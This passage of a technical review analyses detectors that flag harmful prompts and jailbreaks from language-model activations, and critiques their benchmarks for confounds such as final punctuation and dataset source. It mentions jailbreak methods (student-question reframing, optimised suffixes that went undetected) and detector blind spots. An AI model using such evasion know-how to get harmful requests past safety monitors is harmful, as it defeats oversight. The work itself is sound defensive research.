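Here $z_t$ is the position on that path, not a random mixture, and $z_1$ is the path's endpoint. The equation for the path is called the probability-flow equation. For the larger Llama, the trace is a sum of 4,096 derivatives at every step, so developers usually estimate it with random vectors. *FlowGuard* (2026) applies flow matching to detect attempts to copy the intrusion-detection models that protect energy systems. It states that even with an exact value, a developer has to find out for each model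 and dataset whether foreign inputs score low or high.

Denoising loss takes much less compute than likelihood. A detector adds noise to an activation at a few chosen levels, uses the network to predict the velocity at each, and measures the error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses a similar substitute for the likelihood of text, on the grounds that diffusion training derives from a lower bound on log-likelihood.

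A score based on velocity error ranks activations in the same order as likelihood only if it weights the noise levels correctly. For a perfect network, the negative log-likelihood equals the squared velocity error, weighted by $(1-t)/t$ and summed over all noise levels, plus a term that is the same for every activation. The weight is 9 at $t=0.1$ and 1/9 at $t=0.9$. GLP's training loss weights all levels equally, and a score computed at one level leaves out the rest.

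Suppose activations follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Activation A lies four standard deviations (0.4 units) from the centre along the narrow direction, and activation B lies two standard deviations (2 units) away along the wide one. The density at A is about 1/400 of the density at B, so A is far more unusual by likelihood. At $t=0.5$, though, moving from the centre to B raises a perfect network's average error 6.4 times as much as moving to A. The noise obscures variation along the narrow direction, so the loss mostly reflects the wide one. At $t=0.1$ the order reverses, and the increase is about 80 times as large for A as for B.

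Denoising loss also has a version of the entropy problem. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, measure the error in the reconstructed input, which equals the velocity error multiplied by $t^2$ in GLP's notation. Let $V_p(t)$ be the average error of the best possible denoiser for normal data, tested on normal data, and $V_q(t)$ the same for foreign data. They show that when the denoiser for normal data scores both groups,

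$$\text{error on foreign data} - \text{error on normal data} = V_q(t) - V_p(t) + M(t).$$

The mismatch $M(t)$ is the extra error from denoising foreign data with a denoiser trained on other data, and it is never negative. But foreign data can be so easy to denoise that its total error is still lower than the error on the denoiser's own training data.

This happens in the 4,096-dimensional example with the narrow harmful cluster, whose standard deviation is 0.9 along each axis. At $t=0.5$ the difference in difficulty is −215 and the mismatch is only 20, so a perfect denoiser for safe prompts has an average error of 2,048 on safe prompts and about 1,853 on harmful ones. If high error were used as the sign of harm, almost every harmful prompt would rank as more normal than the safe ones, as happened with likelihood.

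Javid and colleagues found the same reversal with real images. They improved detection by also measuring how strongly the denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in its input. This raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method. The same measurement could be made on GLP, but their evidence comes only from images.

### High loss as a sign of harm

Luo and colleagues built GLP to improve interpretability and to correct activations that researchers have edited. Their only remark about detection, made by analogy with image models, is that high loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations". They didn't test this, and no published study appears to have since tested GLP's loss on harmful prompts.

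In one relevant experiment, they pushed the instruction-tuned Llama towards an "evil" persona by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Large additions usually make the text incoherent, so they added noise to the edited activations and used GLP to remove it, which moves activations towards those typical of web text. At the same level of fluency, the model expressed the persona more strongly with this correction than without it. Making activations more typical of web text therefore didn't make the output less malicious. However, the experiment tested the model's replies and didn't measure GLP's loss on harmful requests.

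This result is unsurprising given GLP's training data. If the shares that *Towards Safer Pretraining* found for FineWeb's pages also hold for tokens, that data included about 39 million toxic tokens and 106 million from pages that discuss harmful subjects without being toxic. A request for help with a phishing email uses words and ideas found on many pages about fraud, so it could easily get an ordinary score.

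With a model fitted to web text, formatting is more likely to raise the loss. Chat markers rarely appear on web pages, and they surround both harmless and harmful prompts. FineWeb is a collection of English text, so questions in other languages may also get a high loss. Random strings may too, whether they are attacks, passwords or corrupted files.

A developer could instead train a similar model on safe prompts. Matching GLP's billion vectors would take more than 30 million prompts of 30 tokens each, or far fewer distinct prompts if training repeated each one many times. With less data, a flexible model is more likely to memorise its examples and give low likelihoods to new safe prompts.

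An older study, *DAAIN* (2021), shows that training on the right activations isn't enough. It fitted a normalising flow to a neural network's activations on ordinary inputs, but the flow failed to give lower likelihoods to activations from unfamiliar or adversarially altered inputs. The detector therefore used a classifier on the flow's internal representation instead of the likelihood. GLP's internal representation might be useful too. Luo and colleagues looked for the single internal unit that best identified each of 113 concepts. GLP's units reached an average AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own neurons, but choosing the right unit required labelled examples of each concept.

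### Generative models trained with labels

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained flow-matching models on residual-stream activations paired with written descriptions such as "Be helpful". To classify a text as toxic or not, the flow model partly reverses the flow and then reconstructs the activation, once under each description. The text is given the label whose description produces the smaller reconstruction error. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, this method had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 for three language models.

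This method compares how well an activation is reconstructed under two conditions, so factors that make it easy or hard to reconstruct under both tend to cancel, as in a likelihood ratio. The method also needs labels, and its training data included conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, along with human judgements of which answers were harmless. The result shows that a generative model of activations can represent the difference between toxic and harmless text, but not that toxic text has a low overall density.

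Labels are just as important in PCNET, a detector that its developers describe as a density model. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's false statements as departures from a region of true ones. PCNET uses a small network to reduce the last token's residual stream at the final layer to 128 numbers. A probabilistic circuit then computes a density for those numbers.

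A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated density from simple one-dimensional ones. Some nodes multiply the densities of separate groups of coordinates, treating the groups as independent. Others take weighted averages, which lets the circuit represent several clusters. One pass through the circuit computes the density, without the integral that GLP requires. PCNET also multiplies each coordinate's log-density by a learned factor, so the result no longer integrates to 1. Nielsen and colleagues call the score exact but also describe the circuit's output as unnormalised. If the normalising constant is finite, it is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking.

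PCNET's training set for each language model and benchmark consists of 250 activations from true answers and 250 from false ones. One part of the training loss rewards a high density $p(z^+)$ for true answers, where $z$ is the reduced vector. The other part is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 5 + \log p(z^-) - \log p(z^+)\bigr),$$

which penalises the system unless the false answer's log-density $\log p(z^-)$ is at least 5 nats lower. The network that reduces the activations trains on the same loss, so it can learn to move true and false answers apart. Nielsen and colleagues also used labelled answers to set the alarm threshold.

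Across four language models, PCNET's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three question-answering benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was between 0.66 and 0.81. The language models' own token probabilities averaged only about 0.6. The experiments varied the number of training examples and the size of the reduced vector, but half of the examples were always false answers, so the results don't show how a circuit fitted only to true answers would perform. PCNET works more like a classifier than a one-class detector, because its training makes false answers improbable.

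In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe, using 100 labelled pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then train an autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it, to learn the usual pattern of these probabilities across layers from safe prompts alone. The method flags a prompt when the reconstruction error is large.

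For all three models tested, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 on five kinds of jailbreak absent from training. The autoencoder is trained without unsafe examples, but its inputs are estimates of harm, so an unusual pattern in them is much stronger evidence of harm than an unusual hidden state would be. The safe training prompts were questions about images and the unsafe ones were AdvBench instructions, so the classifiers may have learned differences in format as well as in safety.

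### Autoencoders fitted only to safe prompts

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors fitted without any unsafe examples. They argue that an activation uses only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features and that similar prompts use largely the same ones. Their method clusters safe prompts by these features. One version measures a new prompt's distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features most often active in safe prompts. The other learns which features each cluster needs and measures how badly those features reconstruct the new activation.

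They tested both versions on six language models and compared the results with those of Mahalanobis distance and a linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe prompts. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Language model | Distance from centre | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
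| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

Low density was a useful sign of harm here, since even Mahalanobis distance scored well above chance on every model. The more complex methods improved on it by less than 0.04, except on GPT-oss. The better of the two varied between models, and a developer without unsafe examples would have to choose without knowing which worked better. Chen and colleagues also report that detectors that compress all safe prompts into a single representation did substantially worse.

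The unsafe prompts gathered near a few of the safe clusters, so the same distance from the centre was stronger evidence of harm in some clusters than in others. Adjusting the score separately for each cluster, using a labelled set of less than 1% of the data, brought performance close to optimal.

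## Benchmarks of detectors fitted only to safe prompts

*Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, reports what is probably the broadest test of detectors fitted only to safe prompts, covering 18 benchmarks of toxic posts, harmful requests and jailbreaks. Their detector, T3, uses vectors from separate sentence encoders, not the hidden states of the chat model it protects, so the results are only indirect evidence about a chat model's own activations.

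### Twelve numbers for each prompt

The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts that Ganguly and colleagues treat as safe. The main text lists three public sources: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations from Anthropic. If the appendix is right, the reference set may be less clean than intended, because the researchers found a lot of profanity even in the replies labelled as better in hh-rlhf.

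T3 passes each prompt through three encoders and computes four statistics from each resulting vector. The statistics come from *Forte* (2024), an earlier outlier detector for images. They all depend on balls centred on a prompt, each with a radius equal to the distance to that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour.

| Statistic | Ball drawn around | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | each reference prompt | whether any of the balls contains the new prompt |
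| Density | each reference prompt | how many of the balls contain the new prompt, scaled |
| Recall | the new prompt | the share of reference prompts inside the ball |
| Coverage | the new prompt | whether any reference prompt is inside the ball |

The ball around each prompt extends to other prompts in the same set, either the reference prompts or the batch under test.

T3 learns the usual values of these statistics by splitting the reference set in half and comparing the halves. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to the twelve numbers for each prompt. Like DoSE, it estimates the density of a few summary statistics and flags unusual combinations. It can therefore flag a prompt in an unusually crowded region as well as one in an unusually empty region.

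### Strong on toxic posts, uneven on harmful requests

Ganguly and colleagues compared the harmful texts in each main benchmark with held-out safe prompts from the general reference mixture. The table gives AUROCs for nine of the benchmarks. The last two columns show simple baselines that score the vectors from one encoder directly.

| Harmful texts | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Plain Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours |
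|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.803 |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.630 | 0.772 |
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.274 | 0.425 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.538 | 0.672 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.416 | 0.560 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.225 | 0.379 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.252 | 0.221 |
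| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.450 |

The first three rows are collections of offensive posts and comments, and the other six are mostly requests to an assistant. T3 did far better on the posts and comments than on the requests. AdvBench is the only collection of requests on which it did nearly as well.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples did better where T3 was weak. DuoGuard, a small safety classifier, reached 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on XSTest. The better version of T3 also changes from row to row, and a developer with no harmful examples could not tell which to use.

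### What the reported error rates count

Ganguly and colleagues also report the false positive rate at 95% recall, but their numbers don't fit its definition as the share of safe prompts flagged as harmful. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for one chosen class, are further evidence of this. On a benchmark with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, several useless baselines have an F1 of 0.8333. A detector that labels everything safe gets this score if safe is the chosen class. If harmful were the chosen class, a detector that labelled everything harmful would get 0.44.

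The reported rates are therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. If so, T3 with a Gaussian mixture missed 16% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, 78% in BeaverTails and 81% in XSTest. The 86% quoted earlier for OpenAI's moderation service would be the share of toxic comments it missed, not the share of safe prompts it flagged. The AUROCs are the same under either reading, because swapping the two classes and reversing the score does not change them.

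### What the test batch contributes

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, so T3 can give the same prompt different scores in different company. Let $p$ be the density of safe prompts and $g$ the density of the batch, which contains $n$ prompts. The ball around a prompt $y$ holds about $k/n$ of the batch, so the share of reference prompts inside it is about

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{p(y)}{g(y)} .$$

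Recall therefore estimates a likelihood ratio between safe prompts and the batch. If a benchmark's harmful prompts form a separate batch, $g$ is the density of harmful prompts, and recall estimates the ideal ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Grouping the harmful prompts supplies the same information as labelling each one, even though nobody has labelled them individually. In live traffic, where nearly every prompt is safe, the ratio would be close to 1 almost everywhere.

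This may help explain the good result on AdvBench, which repeats many requests in similar words. If AdvBench prompts are scored together, each has close neighbours in the batch, so its ball is small and contains few reference prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without recall and coverage on four benchmarks. The AUROC fell from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967, and the share of harmful texts missed rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Precision and density, which need no batch, still separated harmful from safe texts well, but at a realistic threshold much of T3's performance depended on the batch. T3's speed tests in a live text-generation system used batches of 32 and did not measure accuracy.

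### The coverage theorem

T3 comes with a proof that coverage can reveal any difference between safe and harmful prompts, even when both occupy the same region. Let $r(y)=p(y)/g(y)$, where $g$ is now the harmful density, and let $\lambda$ be the number of reference prompts divided by the number of test prompts. As both numbers grow, according to Ganguly and colleagues, the average coverage of harmful prompts approaches

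$$1-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\!\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right].$$

This is highest when the two densities are identical and lower otherwise.

The formula needs a small correction because it treats the share of the distribution inside each ball as fixed, but for a fixed $k$ that share varies from ball to ball. Allowing for this replaces $e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}$ with $(1+\lambda r(y))^{-k}$. The conclusion still holds because this function is also convex. When the ratio $r(y)$ varies around its average of 1, the function's average is higher than its value at 1, so coverage is lower.

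But the theorem concerns averages over many harmful prompts. Suppose $k=5$ and $\lambda=1$. Half of the harmful prompts lie where the safe density is a tenth of the harmful density, and half lie where it is 1.9 times the harmful density. The first half have coverage 0.38 and the second half 0.995, for an average of 0.69. Safe prompts scored in a batch of their own average 0.97. Average coverage clearly distinguishes the two groups, yet half of the harmful prompts look slightly more normal than a typical safe one. An operator has to decide about one prompt at a time, and the theorem gives no guarantee for prompts in regions where safe prompts are dense.

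### Requests that looked more normal than safe prompts

The plain Gaussian mixture tests likelihood more directly than T3 because it estimates the density of the prompt vectors themselves. It has eight Gaussians that share one covariance matrix, fitted to vectors of 1,024 numbers. Its AUROC was lowest on MaliciousInstruct, at 0.225, and almost as low on AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest.

A score reversed by mistake is unlikely to explain an AUROC this far below 0.5, because the same mixture scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on all six collections of toxic text, and 0.85 on requests that break policies about computer code. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on harmful requests above 0.5 but push these other results below it. With mathematics problems as the reference, the mixture also distinguished them almost perfectly from texts about subjects such as cooking, which a reversed score would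 have failed to do.

Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC within 0.004 of the mixture's on all twelve benchmarks. This only weakly confirms the mixture's results, because a mixture of Gaussians with a shared covariance is similar to a single Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour baseline is more informative because it assumes no shape for the density. Its AUROC also fell below 0.5 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, so the reversal isn't specific to Gaussians.

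The entropy identity probably explains this if the harmful requests are less varied than the held-out safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues did not measure how varied either group was, so this is a guess. If the reference data included hh-rlhf, some harmful questions may also have looked typical because they resembled its conversations.

The AUROC of 0.944 given earlier for Mahalanobis distance on toxic text comes from a separate illustration, whereas the full benchmarks gave at most 0.73. A related illustration drew its 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca alone. If the one that gave 0.944 did too, its safe texts were more uniform than the full mixture, which would have made toxic posts easier to detect.

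Larger encoders did not clearly help. With an encoder of 8 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, the plain mixture scored between 0.69 and 0.84 on toxic text. The AUROC of T3 with a Gaussian mixture fell from 0.925 to 0.751 on Civil Comments. Ganguly and colleagues did not repeat the tests on harmful requests with the larger encoder.

### Differences of source

T3's best results come from separating instructions written for an assistant from posts written for other people. Even a harmless post about a football match differs from an Alpaca instruction in length, spelling, tone and subject, so a detector could separate posts from instructions perfectly without detecting toxicity. One could test this by scoring the harmless posts from the same collections and counting how many the detector flags.

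This problem is serious because datasets are very easy to tell apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found this in every representation it tested, and also found that the signals for dataset and safety overlap. The direction that a classifier used to detect malicious prompts had 9.2% of its length within a set of 16 directions that identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing the 16 directions improved detection on one unseen dataset by 21.4 percentage points but worsened it on another by 34.4, so simply removing the dataset signal does not reliably preserve the signal for harm.

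Those classifiers were trained on labelled examples of harm. A one-class detector is fitted only to safe prompts, so it can't learn that a prompt's source is irrelevant and is probably more exposed to the problem.

Several of T3's other results have the same weakness. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.998 on policy violations involving code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media, but the safe prompts used for comparison were the general mixture. These results therefore don't show that T3 would accept a harmless question about parental leave or a broken script, though Ganguly and colleagues take them as evidence that harm leaves a consistent geometric trace.

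In the multilingual tests, the one-class SVM achieved an AUROC of about 0.98 on harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Either a sign of harm shared across languages or a feature of the dataset could produce this result. Distinguishing between these explanations would require harmless prompts in each language, like the Swahili translations that Feng and colleagues used.

The test on WildGuardMix should have kept harm and adversarial construction separate, as the collection's labels do. Ganguly and colleagues instead counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label, so flagging a harmless question written as a jailbreak counted as a correct detection. T3's AUROC on this benchmark was between 0.86 and 0.90. The safe half of the test again came from the general mixture, although WildGuardMix has harmless prompts of its own.

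### Safe and harmful prompts from one source

The best-controlled comparison in *Trust The Typical* uses OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake and toxic prompts that they should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a new detector to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.911 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.934 with a one-class SVM. The plain Gaussian mixture reached 0.753, so low density was a sign of harm here, unlike on AdvBench.

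This is good evidence that harmful prompts can be unusual relative to a reference set of closely matched safe prompts. It does not show that T3 avoids over-refusal in general, because the detector was trained on thousands of the prompts that other systems refuse by mistake. A detector fitted to ordinary instructions might well flag them. If the reported error rates count missed harmful prompts, the claimed 75% reduction is in those misses, not in over-refusals.

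In another same-source test, on hh-rlhf, the safe group was the replies annotators preferred and the harmful group was the replies they rejected. Every method scored about 0.5. The paired replies often differed in only a few words. The result is weak evidence about whether the methods detect harm, because a rejected reply may be less helpful than the preferred one without being harmful.

XSTest could have provided a fairer test. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, describes it as a balanced set of safe and harmful queries made to expose over-refusal. Ganguly and colleagues compared its harmful queries with the general mixture rather than with its own safe queries. T3 still scored only 0.58 to 0.68, so it separated these queries poorly from safe prompts even though the difference in source could have helped it.

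T3 was also tested on HILL, a jailbreak method that turns harmful commands into questions from a supposed student. It distinguished HILL's 46 prompts from safe Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, an impressive result against an attack meant to look innocent. But HILL's questions have a recognisable form, and the test included no harmless questions in that form. T3 may therefore have detected the student framing rather than the harmful purpose.

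### New harmless text

Chen and colleagues ran the closest comparable test on hidden states, with unsafe examples that included BeaverTails and HarmBench. A Gaussian mixture fitted to hidden states had an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.94 across their three unsafe categories, depending on the language model. These averages show no sign of the reversal that Ganguly and colleagues found with sentence vectors.

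The change of representation is only one possible reason. Chen and colleagues included harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen in their reference, so the safe and unsafe text differed less in source. They also read the hidden state at the last token of the model's reply rather than the prompt. By then the model has answered or refused, and the safe examples for HarmBench were the model's own refusals.

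Even these results look weaker at a fixed threshold. With 5% false positives, the mixture caught between 34% and 73% of unsafe examples, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples caught between 88% and 96%. The one-class detectors also depended on labels, because the researchers chose their settings by AUROC, which is calculated from labelled examples. On Ministral, raising the number of clusters from 50 to 100 lowered the distance-based detector's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768.

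Chen and colleagues then ran the test that *Trust The Typical* lacks, adding two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference set: HellaSwag, a set of everyday scenarios to complete, and the part of hh-rlhf in which people ask for ordinary help. The new text made up more than half of the harmless test examples. The table shows the results for the distance-based detector. The last column uses a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe text.

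| Language model | AUROC, familiar safe text only | AUROC, new harmless text added | New harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 | 83% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 | 73% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 | 62% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 | 92% |

On three of the six models, the detector now did worse than chance. It had been measuring unfamiliarity, and the original AUROCs were high because the unsafe examples were the only unfamiliar ones in the test. Chat assistants receive requests for ordinary help, so these false alarms matter in practice.

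The detector also failed on jailbreaks, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution by definition. Chen and colleagues attacked two of the guarded models with optimised suffixes on 50 AdvBench requests. The attacks succeeded on 49 requests with Llama 3 and 47 with Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. They had optimised the suffixes only to overcome the models' refusals, not to lower the detector's alarm score.

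The unsafe text and the new harmless text nevertheless tended to fall in different clusters. Of the detector's 50 to 200 clusters, two to nine held half of the unsafe examples and one to three held half of the new harmless ones, and these two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model. An example's cluster therefore often showed whether it was harmful or merely unfamiliar, although its distance from the cluster's centre did not. This is why adjusting the score for each cluster, using labels for 1% of each kind of text (about 3,100 unsafe examples), raised the detector's AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model.

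## Where harmful requests lie in hidden states

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups of prompts, but it doesn't show where either group lies or how widely it spreads. Llorente-Saguer's *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* gives the most detailed measurements of position. It tests the one-angle detector, LatentBiopsy, whose reference direction is the one along which 200 safe prompts vary most.

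### One angle in six small models

The six models come from two families by the same developer, Qwen, and have 0.5 or 0.8 billion parameters. Each family includes a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, which can no longer refuse because its makers removed the direction that produces refusals. The test compared 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with 520 new safe prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions.

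The angles in the table are in radians, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is an estimate that treats both groups as Gaussian.

| Model | Safe angles | Harmful angles | AUROC | Estimated recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, base | 1.161 (0.272) | 1.811 (0.034) | 0.964 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 1.178 (0.267) | 1.801 (0.030) | 0.950 | 1.5% |
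| Qwen3.5, abliterated | 1.175 (0.267) | 1.802 (0.031) | 0.952 | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5, base | 1.819 (0.188) | 1.357 (0.034) | 0.959 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 1.764 (0.183) | 1.316 (0.035) | 0.942 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, abliterated | 1.904 (0.250) | 1.301 (0.052) | 0.937 | 22% |

In every model, the average harmful prompt is 2.3 to 2.5 safe standard deviations from the safe mean, where the density of safe prompts is between a fifteenth and a twentieth of its peak. By this measure, AdvBench requests lie where safe prompts are rare. The standard deviation of their angles is also five to nine times smaller than that of safe prompts.

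### A threshold for one false alarm in a hundred

When set to flag 1% of safe prompts, the detector flags angles more than 2.58 standard deviations from the safe mean. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5, those are angles below 0.490 or above 1.866 radians. Harmful prompts have a mean angle of 1.801 radians with a standard deviation of 0.030, so the upper limit is 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, and the detector flags only about 1.5% of them.

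Recall is this low despite an AUROC of 0.95 because some safe prompts are even more unusual than the harmful ones. A typical harmful prompt is more unusual than about 95% of safe prompts, but the remaining safe prompts are enough to reach the 1% limit on false positives. Because the harmful cluster is so narrow, a small change in the threshold changes recall a lot. Under the same Gaussians, allowing 3.5% false positives instead of 1% would raise recall to about 98%.

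The two Gaussians predict that a threshold catching 90% of harmful prompts would flag 3% of safe ones. The precision that Llorente-Saguer reports at that recall implies a false positive rate of about 10%, ranging from 7% to 13% across the six models. The rate is higher than predicted because safe angles have more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts. The measured AUROC is also lower, at 0.95 compared with the 0.98 that the Gaussians imply.

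A detector could do far better with the same angle if it used the location of the harmful cluster. Under the Gaussians, flagging only angles between 1.75 and 1.85 radians would catch 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. However, finding that range requires examples of harmful prompts.

### The sign of the reference direction

Harmful prompts have larger angles from the reference direction than safe ones in the Qwen3.5 models, but smaller angles in the Qwen2.5 models. Llorente-Saguer leaves this difference between the families unexplained, and gives it as the reason for using an alarm score that flags deviations on both sides.

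The reversal may mean nothing, because the reference vector could point either way along the line of greatest variation, and the published method includes no rule for choosing. Reversing the vector turns every angle $\theta$ into $\pi-\theta$. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5, this would change the safe mean to 1.96 and the harmful mean to 1.34, so harmful prompts would be closer to the reference direction, as in Qwen2.5. The alarm score is the same either way, so the AUROCs aren't affected.

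### How compact the harmful cluster is

An appendix to the same study seems to contradict the finding that harmful prompts cluster tightly. In it, Llorente-Saguer computed the reference direction and the Gaussian from harmful prompts instead of safe ones. New harmful prompts then scored as more unusual than safe ones at every layer of every model. Llorente-Saguer concludes in the appendix that the harmful distribution is "diffuse", but calls it nearly degenerate in the main text.

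Both results can be true because they use different reference directions. Each uses the direction along which its fitted group varies most, so that group tends to look more spread out than any other. Suppose safe vectors have a standard deviation of 10 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and harmful vectors have the reverse. Along either group's main direction, the other group looks ten times tighter, even though both have the same overall spread.

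A group of prompts can have a narrow range of angles and still be spread over a large region. All cities at the same latitude make the same angle with the Earth's axis, but they can be on opposite sides of the world. Under the entropy identity, harmful prompts can have higher average likelihoods than safe ones if they are much less varied. Checking whether they are requires knowing the spread in every direction, which the study doesn't report.

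Llorente-Saguer also tried using angles to the first two, three or four main directions of the safe prompts. Even the best of these versions had an AUROC 0.033 to 0.063 lower than that of the single angle. This resembles the dilution that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, where irrelevant directions hid a useful one.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The study also scored 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the three Qwen3.5 models, these prompts scored as more normal than ordinary safe instructions. When an XSTest prompt was paired with an ordinary instruction in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, the XSTest prompt had the higher alarm score in 28% of pairs. In the Qwen2.5 models, XSTest prompts scored as slightly more unusual than ordinary instructions, with the higher score in 57% of pairs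 for the base model and 61% for the instruction-tuned model.

Violent vocabulary doesn't necessarily lower a prompt's likelihood. XSTest prompts stay close to the safe average in Qwen3.5, possibly because most are short questions built on similar patterns.

The detector separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer of every model. It may be measuring harmful intent, but a simple difference between the two collections could also explain the result.

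### The full stop at the end

A month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) identified such a difference between AdvBench and Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while only about one Alpaca prompt in a thousand ends with punctuation. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99.

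LatentBiopsy reads the hidden state at the last token, and its published method doesn't mention removing punctuation. It probably compared hidden states at full stops with hidden states at words. This would explain why the harmful angles varied so little. It would also explain why the result was the same in abliterated models, since removing the refusal direction would have little effect on how a model represents a full stop.

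LatentBiopsy's results from early layers also suggest a surface cue. Its AUROC was above 0.88 at every layer, including the first few, where attention has had little opportunity to bring information from the rest of the prompt to the last token. By contrast, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which uses a direction learned from labelled prompts, finds that harmful prompts start to separate from harmless ones only after about the eighth of 32 layers.

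In the April study, Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from all prompts and tested 12 small models from four families, including Llama and Gemma. A score fitted only to safe prompts had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77, and its recall at 1% false positives was never above 1.2%. On seven of the 12 models, a randomly chosen direction had a higher AUROC than this score. With only AdvBench and Alpaca, the pair used in March, the score's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.64 on the Qwen models.

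The April test differs from the original in two ways. It measures angles from the average safe prompt instead of the direction of greatest variation, and it takes each coordinate's largest value over all tokens instead of its value at the last token. These changes may account for part of the drop. The largest value also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so prompt length may have affected the scores. That could explain why random directions did as well as they did.

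The April AUROCs also don't show the direction of the difference, because whenever an AUROC fell below 0.5, Llorente-Saguer reversed the score and reported the higher figure. A value of 0.64 could therefore mean that harmful prompts were further from the safe average or closer to it.

The choice of safe prompts strongly affects how well the score separates them from harmful ones. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5, the score separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.63 and from XSTest with 0.97. On the base Gemma, it separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.68 and from XSTest with 0.53.

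### Jailbreaks and sample size

Some jailbreak studies locate prompts by projecting their hidden states onto a plane. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that the resulting plots can change with the number of prompts. With 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks appeared among the harmless prompts, but with 500 of each, they were separate from both the harmless and the harmful ones. In another earlier set-up, with 100 of each type, a straight line separated harmless from harmful prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. When Gao and colleagues increased the harmless and harmful samples to 5,000, no straight line separated them, and about half of the jailbreaks lay among the harmful prompts.

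Small samples are unreliable here because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. These pictures use principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which the sample varies most. With a few dozen prompts of each type, those directions can depend heavily on which prompts the researchers included.

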